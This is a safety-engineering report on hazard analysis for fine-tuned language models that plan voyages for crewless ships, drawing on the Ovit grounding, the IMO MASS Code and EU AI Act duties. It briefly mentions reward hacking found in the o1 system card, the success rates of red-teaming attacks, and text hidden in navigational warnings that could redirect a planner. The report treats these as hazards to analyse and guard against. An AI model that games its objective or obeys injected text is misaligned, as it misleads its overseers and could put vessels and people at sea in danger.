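# Hazard analysis of fine-tuned foundation models in safety-critical systems

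## What a hazard analysis is and what a fine-tuned model adds to it

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that works out, before a system goes into use, how it could injure someone and what would prevent that. Engineers have practised it for decades on chemical plants, aircraft, railways and ships, mostly with methods developed when the parts of a system were valves, relays and people following written procedures. A foundation model is a different sort of part, an AI model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. Some developers now adapt these models for work at sea, where a wrong answer can put a ship aground. This report examines how well the older methods work for systems that contain such models, and what engineers using those methods need from the people who study the models themselves.

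### Harm, hazard, cause, risk and control

Early on 18 September 2013, the chemical tanker Ovit ran onto the Varne Bank in the Dover Strait while following its passage plan, the route that officers draw up before departure. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) concluded in *Grounding of oil/chemical tanker Ovit* (2014) that the plan was unsafe because it ran directly over the bank. According to the trade-press account in Offshore Energy's *MAIB*, an inexperienced junior officer had drawn the plan unsupervised on the ship's electronic chart system, and the master did not check it before sailing. The officer on watch followed the line on the screen and took 19 minutes to realise that the ship was aground. The ship remained aground for just under three hours and had superficial damage.

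The Ovit accident illustrates the field's basic terms. *Harm* is damage to something people value, such as a life, a hull or a coastline. Leveson and Thomas (2018) call it a loss in *STPA Handbook* and let the system's stakeholders decide which losses count. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm. On the Ovit, the hazard was the ship following a route through water too shallow for it. A hazard does not always lead to harm, since a ship can cross a bank safely on a high enough tide. The handbook's definition therefore requires only that the state lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Engineers can influence the ship's route, though they have little control over the tide.

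A *cause* is whatever brings about the hazard. The handbook warns that analysts commonly list causes as hazards. "Inexperienced officer" and "out-of-date chart" are causes, as is "model invented a depth" for an automated planner. A team that starts from a list of causes will focus on the errors it already had in mind and may miss others. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with no more than about seven to ten hazards, each describing a state of the whole system.

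*Risk* is harder to define. *A Guide to Risk Assessment in Ship Ops* (2019) quotes the 2002 definition from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, which combines the frequency and the severity of a consequence. The IMO has since revised the surrounding guidelines several times, according to *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026) by IACS, the association of ship classification societies. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, rejects the probability of failures as the basis for risk and defines it by how well the system's controls keep its behaviour within safe limits. The disagreement matters in practice for a newly fine-tuned planner, which has no operating record from which to calculate a frequency.

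A *control* is anything that keeps the hazard from arising or limits the harm if it does. The Ovit had several, and the ship insurer Steamship Mutual describes how each failed. A menu option set to "Never" had effectively disabled the alarm for shallow-water contours. The ship set off another alarm when it crossed the 13-metre safety depth seven minutes before grounding, but the buzzer did not work. The alarm for straying from the planned track did not sound either, although the ship was more than 200 metres off the line. The insurer adds that this last alarm could have helped only if the planned route had been safe. This matters for an automated planner because much of the equipment on a ship's bridge compares the ship with its plan, which does not protect the ship if the plan itself is unsafe.

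The bulk carrier Muros grounded after failures similar to those on the Ovit. The officer of the watch revised a route on the master's instruction, but the master never saw the result. MAIB's *Grounding of bulk carrier Muros* also lists safeguards in the chart system that the crew had ignored, overlooked or disabled.

### Four methods and the direction each one takes

**Fault trees** work backward from a hazard to its causes. Analysts put the unwanted event at the top, such as "ship sails on a route over the bank", and break it down into the events that could produce it, joined by AND if all of them must happen and by OR if any one is enough. Given a probability for each event at the bottom, they can calculate the probability of the event at the top. In an invented example, a planner draws an unsafe route on one voyage in 1,000 and a checker misses one unsafe route in 100, so a ship sets out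 on an unsafe route on one voyage in 100,000 (1/1,000 × 1/100). This multiplication is valid only if the two errors are independent. A planner and a checker that use the same outdated chart can fail together, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes **failure modes and effects analysis** (FMEA) as a bottom-up method in which analysts consider how each component could fail and predict how that failure would affect the rest of the system. On the Ovit, FMEA would have found the dead buzzer. It might well have missed the route, because an officer could plot a course across a sandbank without any component failing.

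**HAZOP**, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the process industries. A team takes what the designers intended at each point and applies guide words such as "no", "less" or "late" to imagine departures from it. The team then works back from each departure to possible causes and forward to possible consequences. For example, applying "less" to the water under the keel leads the team to consider a grounding on the Varne Bank.

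**STPA** (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) works from hazard to cause, like a fault tree, but can also find hazards that arise when nothing has failed. Analysts first draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back. They then look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in some context. Not giving a needed command also counts. Finally, they look for the reasons each unsafe control action might occur.

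Sources disagree about how much better STPA is than other methods, and its inventors have written the most about it. The 2018 handbook reports many comparisons, and in all of them STPA found everything the older methods found and more. Leveson's 2026 paper is more cautious, at least about HAZOP. It says that there have been very few scientific comparisons and that the published ones have methodological weaknesses. The comparison Leveson rates highest concerns a carbon dioxide removal unit at a fertilizer plant. An experienced HAZOP team had examined the unit before it started up and produced 436 actions, but had missed the need to cut off a seal gas supply valve when another part of the plant tripped. This omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team less than half the size, with less than half the time, worked from the same pre-operation information without knowing about the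 fire and found the problem.

That result is impressive, but it comes from one plant, where HAZOP had already missed something before the comparison began. The two methods seem to be good at different things. Leveson's list of what the HAZOP team had not adequately considered is mostly about automation: unsafe logic in controllers, missing feedback, and operators' wrong assumptions about what the software would do. A crewless ship with a language model planning its voyages has plenty of all three, so there is a good case for using both methods.

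### Unsafe while working as designed

In Leveson's account, unsafe software is usually doing what its developers intended, in a system where that behaviour is dangerous, rather than breaking down as a pump does. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected touchdown. Unfolding the legs also produced a false touchdown signal. This was expected behaviour for the sensors, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software therefore met its requirements even though it stopped the engines while the lander was still 40 metres up.

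The same handbook describes a less serious case. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The state's car ferries carried the cars with their engines off, which triggered the device, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

Car makers use the heading *safety of the intended functionality* for harm that occurs when no part is broken but a function is inadequate for the conditions it meets. An automated voyage planner could easily cause such harm. Suppose its developer trains it on thousands of good passage plans, all from ships with crews. Those plans may pass close to fishing grounds because the navigators knew somebody would be on the bridge keeping a lookout. A model that reproduces the plans faithfully has done what its training aimed at, but its routes could be dangerous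 for a ship with nobody aboard.

The phrase "as designed" means little for a learned model. The Polar Lander had written requirements, and an investigator could find the one that was missing. A planner trained on examples has a goal and its training data, so there may be no clear answer to whether a bad route is a malfunction or a shortcoming of the intended function. Hazard analysis does not have to settle this, since the hazard is the same either way, but an analyst who looks only for malfunctions will miss hazards.

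### What fine-tuning is

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, define foundation models as models trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Large language models are the main kind discussed here. A large language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first round of training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting text from an enormous collection. The model's maker usually then adds some safety training. The resulting model, which the next developer receives, is called the *base model*.

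Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples for a particular use. For a voyage planner, each example might pair a request (ports, draught, date of sailing) with a passage plan that a competent navigator would accept. Training on each example shifts the model's weights slightly towards producing similar plans. The developer relies on these examples, rather than an explicit rule, to teach the model how much water to leave under the keel.

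Several groups have done something similar for ships. In *Llamarine*, Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2025) trained a general model further on maritime textbooks, research publications and Wikipedia text. *Navigation-GPT* (2025) describes a navigation and collision-avoidance system that uses a language model fine-tuned on data that follow the international collision regulations. Its developers used low-rank adaptation, which reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In October 2025, the UK Hydrographic Office and the company Marine AI began adapting a language model to turn sailing directions and radio navigation warnings into structured data for autonomous vessels (Dharma, 2025). The partners planned to demonstrate the result on the water at Plymouth in spring 2026, according to ADS's *World-first research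 project launched in Plymouth*, but no published results have turned up.

A fine-tuned model creates new difficulties for the hazard analyst. FMEA needs a list of the ways a component can fail. Engineers have such lists for pumps, but a model that can produce any text can be wrong in an open-ended range of ways, and many of its wrong answers look like good ones.

A fine-tuned model such as the planner inherits most of its abilities, and many of its habits, from a base model that somebody else usually made and may not let anyone inspect. In *What’s Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) discuss safety engineers who have to build a closed-source general model into a safety-critical system. They think the way such models are developed can be too complex for established assurance methods to handle. Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Safety Paradox*, reach much the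 same view about critical infrastructure after reviewing 333 sources, though theirs is a judgement about where things are heading, not a measurement.

The developer also cannot assume that whatever was safe about the base model is still safe after fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that fine-tuning for a task can compromise a model's safety. Williams and colleagues add that developers who modify a model can also raise the risk simply by making it more capable.

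### Upstream and downstream

Two groups already work on the safety of such systems, but they have had little to do with each other. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) set out to bring them together. *Upstream* safety is work on a general model apart from any particular use, to find out, for instance, whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. *Downstream* safety is traditional safety engineering, in which people take a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on certain roads, at certain speeds and in certain weather, and work out what harm could follow.

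The paper distinguishes three routes from AI to application. In the first, developers build a narrow model for one job, such as detecting pedestrians. They and everyone downstream know the context throughout, so ordinary safety engineering applies. In the second, people use a general model unchanged for whatever purpose they choose. There is no single context to analyse, so the safety work has to be upstream. In the third, a developer adapts a general model to one purpose, and neither ordinary safety engineering nor upstream work is enough alone. The application has a definite context and hazards, but only upstream work has examined the capabilities and weaknesses that its central component already has. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a language model fine-tuned to calculate voyage plans for autonomous vessels.

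Some upstream findings are useful to an analyst because they concern ordinary weaknesses, such as making up facts or answering differently when the same request is reworded. Either could put a ship on a sandbank, and an analyst who knows that the base model has such a weakness knows where to look first. Much other upstream work is too remote to help; whether a model will help someone build a bomb is irrelevant to tides in the Dover Strait. A more serious objection to relying on upstream findings is that fine-tuning changes the model, so a finding about the base model may no longer hold for the planner. The paper does not settle whether it does, and probably no general argument can, so somebody has to compare the two models.

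Much else in the paper is also proposal. McDermid and colleagues suggest classes of deviation, which are general ways a foundation model can depart from what people intended. Analysts would then make these specific to each application, an idea the paper calls speculative in a footnote. The paper names the voyage planner but does not analyse it. McDermid and colleagues also want more of the analysis automated, but early results are poor. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), only 19% to 37% of the scenarios the models produced were valid. Those models date from 2025 at the latest, and newer ones may well do better, but these results do not justify handing a HAZOP over to a model.

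### Has anyone done it since?

Apparently no one has published a full hazard analysis of a fine-tuned voyage planner. Six searches across research papers, the wider web and the news found none. That is a limited check, and a shipping company or a classification society could have an unpublished one.

Work on hazard analysis for autonomous ships and work on foundation models at sea exist separately. STPA is already used for autonomous ships, and *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) reports that researchers regard it as one of the most promising tools there because it does not need a large record of past accidents. Twomey, in a thesis that McDermid supervised at York, developed a framework for assuring the safety of maritime autonomy over its whole life. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) applies a model that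 handles both images and text to safety manoeuvres at sea. The setting is close to voyage planning, but the task is different and the paper is not a hazard analysis.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies STPA to advanced AI in general. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) is closest in form, since it applies STPA to an actual hazard analysis tool built around a language model. The hazards it identified included an unlogged model call and a report emailed with unresolved validation errors, both faults in the software around the model. A hazard analysis of a voyage planner would need to cover that surrounding software as well as what a wrong answer does to a ship.

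This scarcity extends beyond shipping. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found that outside traditional safety-critical fields such as autonomous vehicles, studies of hazard analysis for machine learning mostly discuss its potential. Anyone who wants to see the whole procedure applied to a fine-tuned planner has to assemble it from separate sources.

### The order of the work

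In an invented example, a fine-tuned language model plans coastal voyages for a ship with no crew aboard. Before the ship sails, a conventional program called the *route checker* tests each proposed route against charts, tides and warnings. The model does roughly the job that the junior officer did on the Ovit, and the route checker does the master's job.

The analysts first define the vessel, the model's exact task, and the waters and conditions the planner is meant for, because they cannot say which outputs would be hazardous without them. Next they collect what is already known about the base model and check what fine-tuning has changed, so that they do not rely on findings that no longer apply. They then apply guide words to the voyage plan to find ways it could be unsafe, and use STPA to find unsafe interactions among the model, the other software and the people ashore. They run tests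 after identifying the hazards, because the hazards determine what is worth testing, and use the results to help estimate the risk. They can then choose controls, taking care that a single error cannot defeat several of them at once.

The last step is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) builds its case around the whole system, not the model alone. A modular case would let the developer revise the part about the base model without rewriting the part about the ship. Revisions will be needed soon, because analysts must return to an earlier step whenever there is a new version of the base model, new training examples or a new stretch of coast.

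## Defining the vessel, the model's task and the limits of its use

Waypoints that are safe for a ship drawing three metres may ground one drawing six, and a route that is deep enough at high tide may be too shallow four hours later. Analysts therefore begin by describing the ship, the waters, the model's inputs and outputs, and the person or system that acts on the outputs. For ships without crews, an international code now covers much of what that description should contain.

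### The MASS Code

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can operate to some degree without human interaction. In May 2026 the Maritime Safety Committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted its first set of rules for these ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. The adoption followed almost a decade of talks and trials, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). The Code applies to cargo ships and took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary for now.

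MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* gives the timetable for a binding version of the Code. In December 2026 the committee was due to re-establish a working group to plan a phase for gathering experience with the voluntary Code, but a search early that month found no report of what the committee had decided. The IMO intends to develop the binding version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Cargo ships last for decades, so a crewless one ordered today would probably spend most of its life under the binding rules.

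A company that wants approval for such a ship applies to the maritime authority of the country whose flag the ship flies. Chapter 6 of the Code sets out five steps, which may overlap: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. All five are based on the *concept of operations*, a document describing the ship, its automatic and remote functions, and the people who supervise them. If the concept of operations later changes, the company should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. IMO gives the example of a shore centre that is approved to control one ship and then takes on a second. Its operators then have less attention to give the first ship, even though that ship has not changed.

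The effect of this rule depends on how precisely the company writes its concept of operations. The statement "A language model plans the voyages" remains true after the developer retrains the model on new examples or switches to another base model, although the plans may be quite different. If the company names the model version and the training set in the document, it has to consider whether the rule applies each time either one changes.

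The Code's standard throughout is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". The company and the authority have to agree on criteria for judging that, which could be hard because conventional ships are not always run well. The Ovit was a conventional ship with a full set of officers, but its master had not checked the plan. Presumably "expected" refers to how a crew ought to run a ship, which is a stricter test than what crews do on average. A voyage planner's output would then be compared with a competent officer's plan that another officer has checked.

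Chapter 7 covers the risk assessment. The assessors should consider familiar hazards such as fire, cyber incidents and software failure. They should also consider "systemic" hazards, which can arise from unforeseen interactions between parts of the system, as with the Mars Polar Lander's touchdown signal. The methods the Code refers readers to include STPA, for which it cites Leveson and Thomas's handbook. Safeguards should cope with single failures and with foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. They should consist mainly of independent layers, with more layers where the risk is greater.

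The chapter's opening sentence, which calls for an assessment of risks to persons on board, the environment and the ship itself, fits a crewless ship badly. With nobody on board, a bad voyage plan could still kill people on fishing boats, yachts and ferries. Other chapters mention human life and other ships, but a team that worked only from that opening sentence could leave out the most serious harm.

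### The operational envelope and the fallback state

The *operational envelope* describes what the ship can do and the conditions in which it can do it safely. It covers the area, the traffic, the weather, the connection to shore and the division of work between people and machines. An annex to the Code suggests limits such as a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles. A person or a program can check whether the ship is within a numerical limit like this, which is not possible with a vague one such as "light traffic".

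Each system aboard also has its own limits, which the Code calls its operational design domain. For a voyage planner, these might be a list of ports, a range of draughts and the languages of incoming warnings. If one system goes beyond its limits but the ship can still operate within its envelope, the ship is in a *degraded state*. A planner that breaks down before departure is a mild case, since the ship can wait in port while a navigator draws up the plan by hand.

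If the ship leaves its envelope, it should enter a *fallback state* that its designers have chosen in advance. For a coastal ship, this might mean anchoring or holding position clear of traffic. The fallback state must not create an intolerable risk, as anchoring in a busy channel would. Some ships may need several independent fallback states. Under the Code, a ship is in an unsafe state if it is operating outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state.

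A planner that runs only before departure still affects what happens when something breaks, because the route determines where the ship will be. A ship that loses its connection in an open bay can anchor, but in a narrow dredged channel with other ships close behind, it may have no safe way to stop. A route can therefore be deep enough along its whole length and still leave the ship with no fallback state within reach for an hour. Depth checks alone would not find this, so the definition must also limit how far the ship may go from a place where it can stop.

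According to the Code, an autonomous system should also be able to detect whether it is within its limits. This is difficult for a language model. If someone asks it for a route to a port that was not in its training examples, it may well write one anyway, in the same format and with the same apparent confidence as its other routes. Ordinary software can catch such orders by checking each one against a list of approved ports and draughts before it reaches the model, but it cannot as easily recognise a warning phrased in a way that was absent from the training examples.

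The sections on human oversight require every ship to have a human master at all times, who may be ashore if nobody is aboard. The people in charge should be able to understand what the system produces, check its decisions and override it, with ample time and enough information to do this. They should always be ready to take over an automatic function. If a fault forces a fleet to withdraw its planning model, somebody therefore has to be able to draw up the plans without it the same day. A company that replaces its navigators with the model may save money but lose this ability.

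Chapter 9 covers design, including data quality, spare capacity for when components fail, and record-keeping. The ship's systems should log automated decisions in enough detail for investigators to reconstruct what happened, and keep the data for at least 30 days. That period looks short for a planner, because an error that spoils only a few plans a year will not show up as a pattern in one month's records. A useful log would also include the exact text the model received, the model version and the plans that someone rejected.

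The Code's chapter on software adds that decision-making should be transparent and explainable, and its data sources auditable. Few developers who fine-tune another company's model could meet this fully, since they often do not know what data the base model was trained on. An engineer can trace a conventional program's rejection of a route to a rule and a charted depth, but has no comparable way to trace a language model's choice of waypoint. Pairing the model with a conventional checker helps in part, because an engineer can then trace why a plan passed, though not why the model preferred it to another. It is unclear whether a maritime authority would accept this as an explanation.

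### Planning a voyage and avoiding a collision

The Code divides navigation into four jobs: planning the voyage, keeping track of the surroundings, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the plan while monitoring progress. A ship can automate any of them and leave the others to people. Researchers have tried language models for more than one of these jobs. Navigation-GPT and *CORALL* are both designed to avoid collisions. In *CORALL*, a language model receives navigation data and risk measures and supervises the software that follows the path and avoids other ships. Its developers demonstrated it on a high-speed ship model.

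Planning and collision avoidance both produce courses and speeds, but they need quite different safety analyses, mainly because a plan leaves much more time for checking than a manoeuvre does. A voyage plan is finished hours before the ship needs it. Software can test every leg against the chart, and a person can read the plan, query it and send it back. Rejecting it delays the ship while it is still tied to a quay. Two ships approaching head-on at 12 knots each close at 24 knots, so they cover the last four nautical miles in ten minutes, and they keep closing if a manoeuvre is rejected. There is also less to check a manoeuvre against, because the right one depends on what the other ship does next, which a chart does not show.

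The model's task determines which safeguards are available. With a planner, analysts can ask how often the check on its plans would miss a bad one. With a model that avoids collisions, they have to rely much more on the model itself, or on a simpler system that can take over within seconds. A developer can test a planner by running last year's voyage orders through it and comparing the results with the plans that navigators drew. To test collision avoidance, the developer has to simulate other ships that react to what the model does.

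A bad manoeuvre is over in minutes, but a bad plan can lead a ship towards a bank all night without setting off an off-track alarm, because the ship is on its planned track. A planning model that serves a whole fleet may also repeat its mistake on every ship. Plans also have to leave room for collision-avoidance manoeuvres, even though the planner does not make them. A ship that turns to avoid a ferry leaves its planned track, and if that track runs close to a shoal, the turn may put the ship aground.

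Under the Code, a system that draws up voyage plans for a ship with a crew ashore should have a way to ensure that they are safe, access to all the nautical data it needs, and a format in which the master can approve them. The ship's navigation system should not be able to use a plan, or any change to one, until the master has verified and approved it.

### Teaching a vessel to read warnings in Plymouth

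The real project most similar to the planner in the invented example is the UK Hydrographic Office and Marine AI's project in Plymouth, though its task is narrower than planning. Uncrewed vessels currently depend on people to interpret warnings and sailing directions. Ship Management International's *World-first project launched in Plymouth to teach autonomous vessels to ‘read’* describes an eight-month programme in which Marine AI fine-tunes its own baseline language model to interpret these texts instead. The model's output goes to GuardianAI, the company's software for controlling uncrewed vessels, and to the human operators' display.

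*How AI can assist in hydrographic workflows* (UKHO, 2026), an interview with the hydrographic office's data scientist Hannah Brown about related work, explains why such text is hard to process. Notices about changes at sea arrive from offices around the world, often as PDF files, and may mix tables, descriptive passages and coordinates in many formats. If a model reads a wreck's latitude of 50°30' (50 degrees 30 minutes) as 50.30 degrees, it misplaces the wreck by 12 nautical miles.

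For the demonstration planned for spring 2026, the partners chose ZeroUSV's uncrewed vessel, the Oceanus12. Nothing published so far seems to confirm that the demonstration took place. Two other events in Plymouth are easy to confuse with it. In June 2026, Marine AI showed that it could keep navigating when satellite positioning fails, according to Marine Technology News' *UK Subsea Trials Site Completes First Major Test*. In a trial reported that August, ZeroUSV launched two small sailing drones from the 12-metre Oceanus12, which was running GuardianAI. Neither account mentions a language model reading warnings. An analyst would most want to know how often the Plymouth model misses a warning or puts one in the wrong place, but there is no public figure for this.

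The announcement also shows how much depends on where the output goes. Its stated aim is for vessels to respond to warnings without waiting for human interpretation. If GuardianAI uses a warning to alter the voyage plan, the master of a ship under the MASS Code would have to approve the change. If it uses the warning to steer around an obstacle straight away, the task is closer to collision avoidance, and a misread position could reach the rudder before anyone has looked at it. The same model, with the same error rate, would need a different analysis in each case. (The Code was written for much larger ships than the Oceanus12, though governments may apply it to small ones as far as practicable.)

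The partners expect their results to inform S-100, a new international standard for navigational data. For now, a person or a language model has to read the text of the warnings. If hydrographic offices eventually issue every warning in a form that ordinary software can read, a planner will not need a language model for this part of the job, and the hazard of misreading will largely disappear.

### The invented example

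The ship in the invented example is a coastal cargo ship with nobody aboard. It draws 5.5 metres, and its operator requires at least 1.5 metres of water under the keel, so it needs water at least 7.0 metres deep. The depth is the charted depth plus the height of the tide. Over a bank charted at 5.8 metres, a tide of 1.6 metres gives 7.4 metres of water, and the ship may cross. If it arrives two hours late and the tide has dropped to 0.9 metres, the depth will be only 6.7 metres. The ship would still float, but with less water under the keel than the operator requires. A plan therefore has to give times and speeds as well as positions.

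The ship belongs to a fleet that needs 2,000 voyage plans a year, or five to six a day. At that volume, a mistake that spoils one plan in 1,000 would occur about twice a year across the fleet. A navigator who drew up 50 plans a year and erred at the same rate would make that mistake about once in 20 years, and might never learn of it.

A fine-tuned language model ashore reads the voyage order, the weather forecast and the navigational warnings in force. It writes a structured list of the warnings, with the position, type and dates of each, and the plan, a series of waypoints with times and speeds. The model is not given charts or tide tables, so anything it has learned about water depth comes from its training. The route checker does have them, so the two programs together can have the nautical data that a planning system should have under the Code, but the model alone does not.

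The route checker then tests the plan. It cannot read free text, so it takes the warnings from the model's list and does not check the plan against any warning the model leaves out. If the plan passes, it goes to a supervisor ashore, who approves it or sends it back. Since the Code reserves approval for the master, the supervisor must be the ship's master. Aboard the ship, a separate conventional system avoids collisions without using the language model.

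The model's task ends there. It does not steer, talk to other ships or choose a fallback state. If a new warning arrives after departure, the model may draft a revised plan, which must pass the same check and approval as the first. If that would take too long, the supervisor orders the ship to anchor or hold position. Without this rule, the planner could gradually come to be used for urgent decisions at sea, a use nobody had analysed.

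### Losses and hazards

The operator, the maritime authority and other interested parties next decide which losses they want to prevent. In the example there are four:

- death or injury, above all to people on other vessels
- damage to the ship, other vessels or structures such as wind turbines
- pollution
- cargo that arrives late or not at all

The Code's definition of a hazard covers threats to life, health, property and the environment, so late cargo would not normally count. It is on the list because a planner that refused every voyage would prevent the other three losses, but no operator would keep using it. Delay also matters for safety because it puts pressure on the supervisor to approve a doubtful plan.

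From these losses the analysts work back to the states of the ship that could lead to them.

| Hazard | Main losses |
|---|---|
| The ship follows a route that leaves less than 1.5 metres of water under its keel. | Damage, pollution, late cargo |
| The ship passes too close to another vessel, a structure or a known obstruction. | Death or injury, damage, pollution |
| The ship enters an area that is closed or dangerous at the time, such as a firing range in use. | Death or injury, damage |
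| The ship is outside its operational envelope and has not reached a fallback state. | All four |
| The ship is in a place from which it could not reach a fallback state if it needed one. | All four |

The first hazard begins well before the ship touches the bottom. With 1.2 metres under its keel, the ship in the tidal example is undamaged and still moving, but it has used up some of the allowance for waves, chart errors and the way a moving ship sits lower in shallow water. Setting the limit there lets the analysts detect the hazard while there is still time to act.

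The second hazard stays on the planner's list even though another system avoids collisions. A route through a fishing fleet at dawn gives that system dozens of difficult encounters that a longer route would have prevented. An analyst who assigned collisions entirely to the other system's team would miss the route's contribution, and that team might miss it too, because they would probably take the route as given.

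The five hazards are defined without reference to the language model, so they would be the same if a junior officer drew the plans, and they will stay the same if the developer replaces the model next year. The ways the ship could get into these states depend on the model, and studies of the base model already provide some evidence about them.

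## Using what is known about the base model

Before a developer of ship software fine-tunes a base model, the model's maker has tested it, and outside researchers often have too. Hardly any of these tests concern ships, but analysts can still use the results by turning each one into a question about their own vessel and testing the fine-tuned planner to answer it.

### Sources of evidence

A *system card* is a document in which a model's maker describes how it tested the model and what risks it found. In the card for o1, a reasoning model announced in 2024, OpenAI rated the model low or medium risk in each of its categories, which covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Those ratings don't help an analyst judge whether a voyage plan is safe. But McDermid, Jia and Habli note in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that the tests also found *reward hacking*,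 in which a model earns a good score without doing what its developers wanted. Reward hacking could matter a great deal in a voyage planner, so analysts should read the individual test results as well as the overall ratings.

Capability and safety evaluations measure a model's success rate on a fixed set of tasks. An average over many tasks can hide a weakness in the one that matters. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports a mean safety score of 73.2%, with individual models scoring between 52.4% and 86.2%. No model did consistently well in all ten areas tested, and unqualified professional advice was among the areas where models remained weak. A developer choosing a base model for navigation would learn more from its score in that area than from its average.

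In *red teaming*, people try to make a model misbehave. A successful attack proves that the failure is possible, but readers can learn little from an unsuccessful one unless they know how skilled the attackers were and how long they tried. McDermid and colleagues observe that attacks on general models have succeeded tens of percent of the time, whereas safety engineers may aim for a rate of one dangerous failure in a million hours, though they add that the comparison means little without a context of use. In the invented fleet, only the company's staff write voyage orders, so a crude attack through the order would need an insider. But warnings and forecasts come from outside, so analysts should ask whether text hidden in one could redirect the planner.

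Incident reports show what has gone wrong in real use, including failures no tester thought of. They rarely record how many times the system worked, so they usually cannot give a failure rate. They also depend on somebody noticing the problem. If the tide had been higher when the tanker Ovit crossed the Varne Bank, it might not have grounded, and there might have been no report on its passage plan.

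Analysts cannot tell from these sources which findings matter for their system. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, argue that this depends on what people use the model for. A tendency to make things up may be harmless in brainstorming but serious in a summary of search results. The IBM researchers think the field has put much more effort into cataloguing and measuring risks than into working out which ones apply to a given use. They also warn that information about a bought-in model is often scattered or missing.

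### What model providers have to disclose

In the European Union, developers have a legal right to some of this information. The AI Act requires companies that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to prepare and update documentation for anyone who intends to build the model into another system. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires this documentation to give developers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations.

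The minimum contents listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII* are less extensive. They include the model's intended tasks, its architecture and licence, the format and maximum size of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data, but not test results or known ways of failing. Providers must record their evaluation results, but in separate documentation that authorities can request. The developer of a voyage planner is therefore entitled to know the base model's maximum input length, but would have to rely on the general wording about limitations to find out how many warnings the model tends to miss in an input that long.

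Providers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to give developers, on request, further information they need to understand a model's capabilities and limitations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, which reproduces the relevant part of the code. Providers normally have 14 days to respond, and they may protect trade secrets. Asking how accuracy changes with input length is more likely to get a useful answer than asking whether the model is safe.

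Providers that publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which the Act presumes of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer may thus have to choose between a closed model that comes with documentation and an open one that it can test freely but whose provider does not have to supply documentation. For models already on the market before 2 August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

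A company that fine-tunes a model does not usually become a model provider with duties of its own. Under the Commission's guidelines, that happens only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. This could leave a gap: if one company makes a general model, a second adapts it to maritime language and a third turns the result into a voyage planner, the second would not normally have a provider's duty to document its changes, although they could cause a bad route. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) makes the general point that real supply chains are often more complicated than the roles the Act defines.

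Amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 did not suspend or delay these duties, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the requests covered model safety and security, copyright, and summaries of training data. They did not cover the documentation for developers, so it is too early to tell how much detail the AI Office will expect in it.

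The Act has a stronger rule for AI systems it classes as high-risk, whose providers must agree in writing with their suppliers, including model suppliers, on the information and technical access the providers need. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Marine equipment has its own EU directive, and it is unclear whether a planner running on a computer ashore would count as marine equipment. A developer would do better to put its information needs into the contract with the model's provider than to wait for the law to settle this.

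### Deviation classes

Analysts would ideally have a list of failure modes for foundation models, like those engineers have for pumps and valves, but upstream research so far offers more general findings. It is well known, for example, that models can go wrong through reward hacking or under *distributional shift*, when the situations they meet in use differ from those in their training data. McDermid and colleagues compare both to the *physics of failure*, the engineering study of processes such as corrosion and fatigue that make parts fail. An engineer who knows that salt water corrodes steel knows which pipes to inspect, though not which one will leak. McDermid and colleagues call the equivalent processes in foundation models *deviation classes*, adapting a term from HAZOP.

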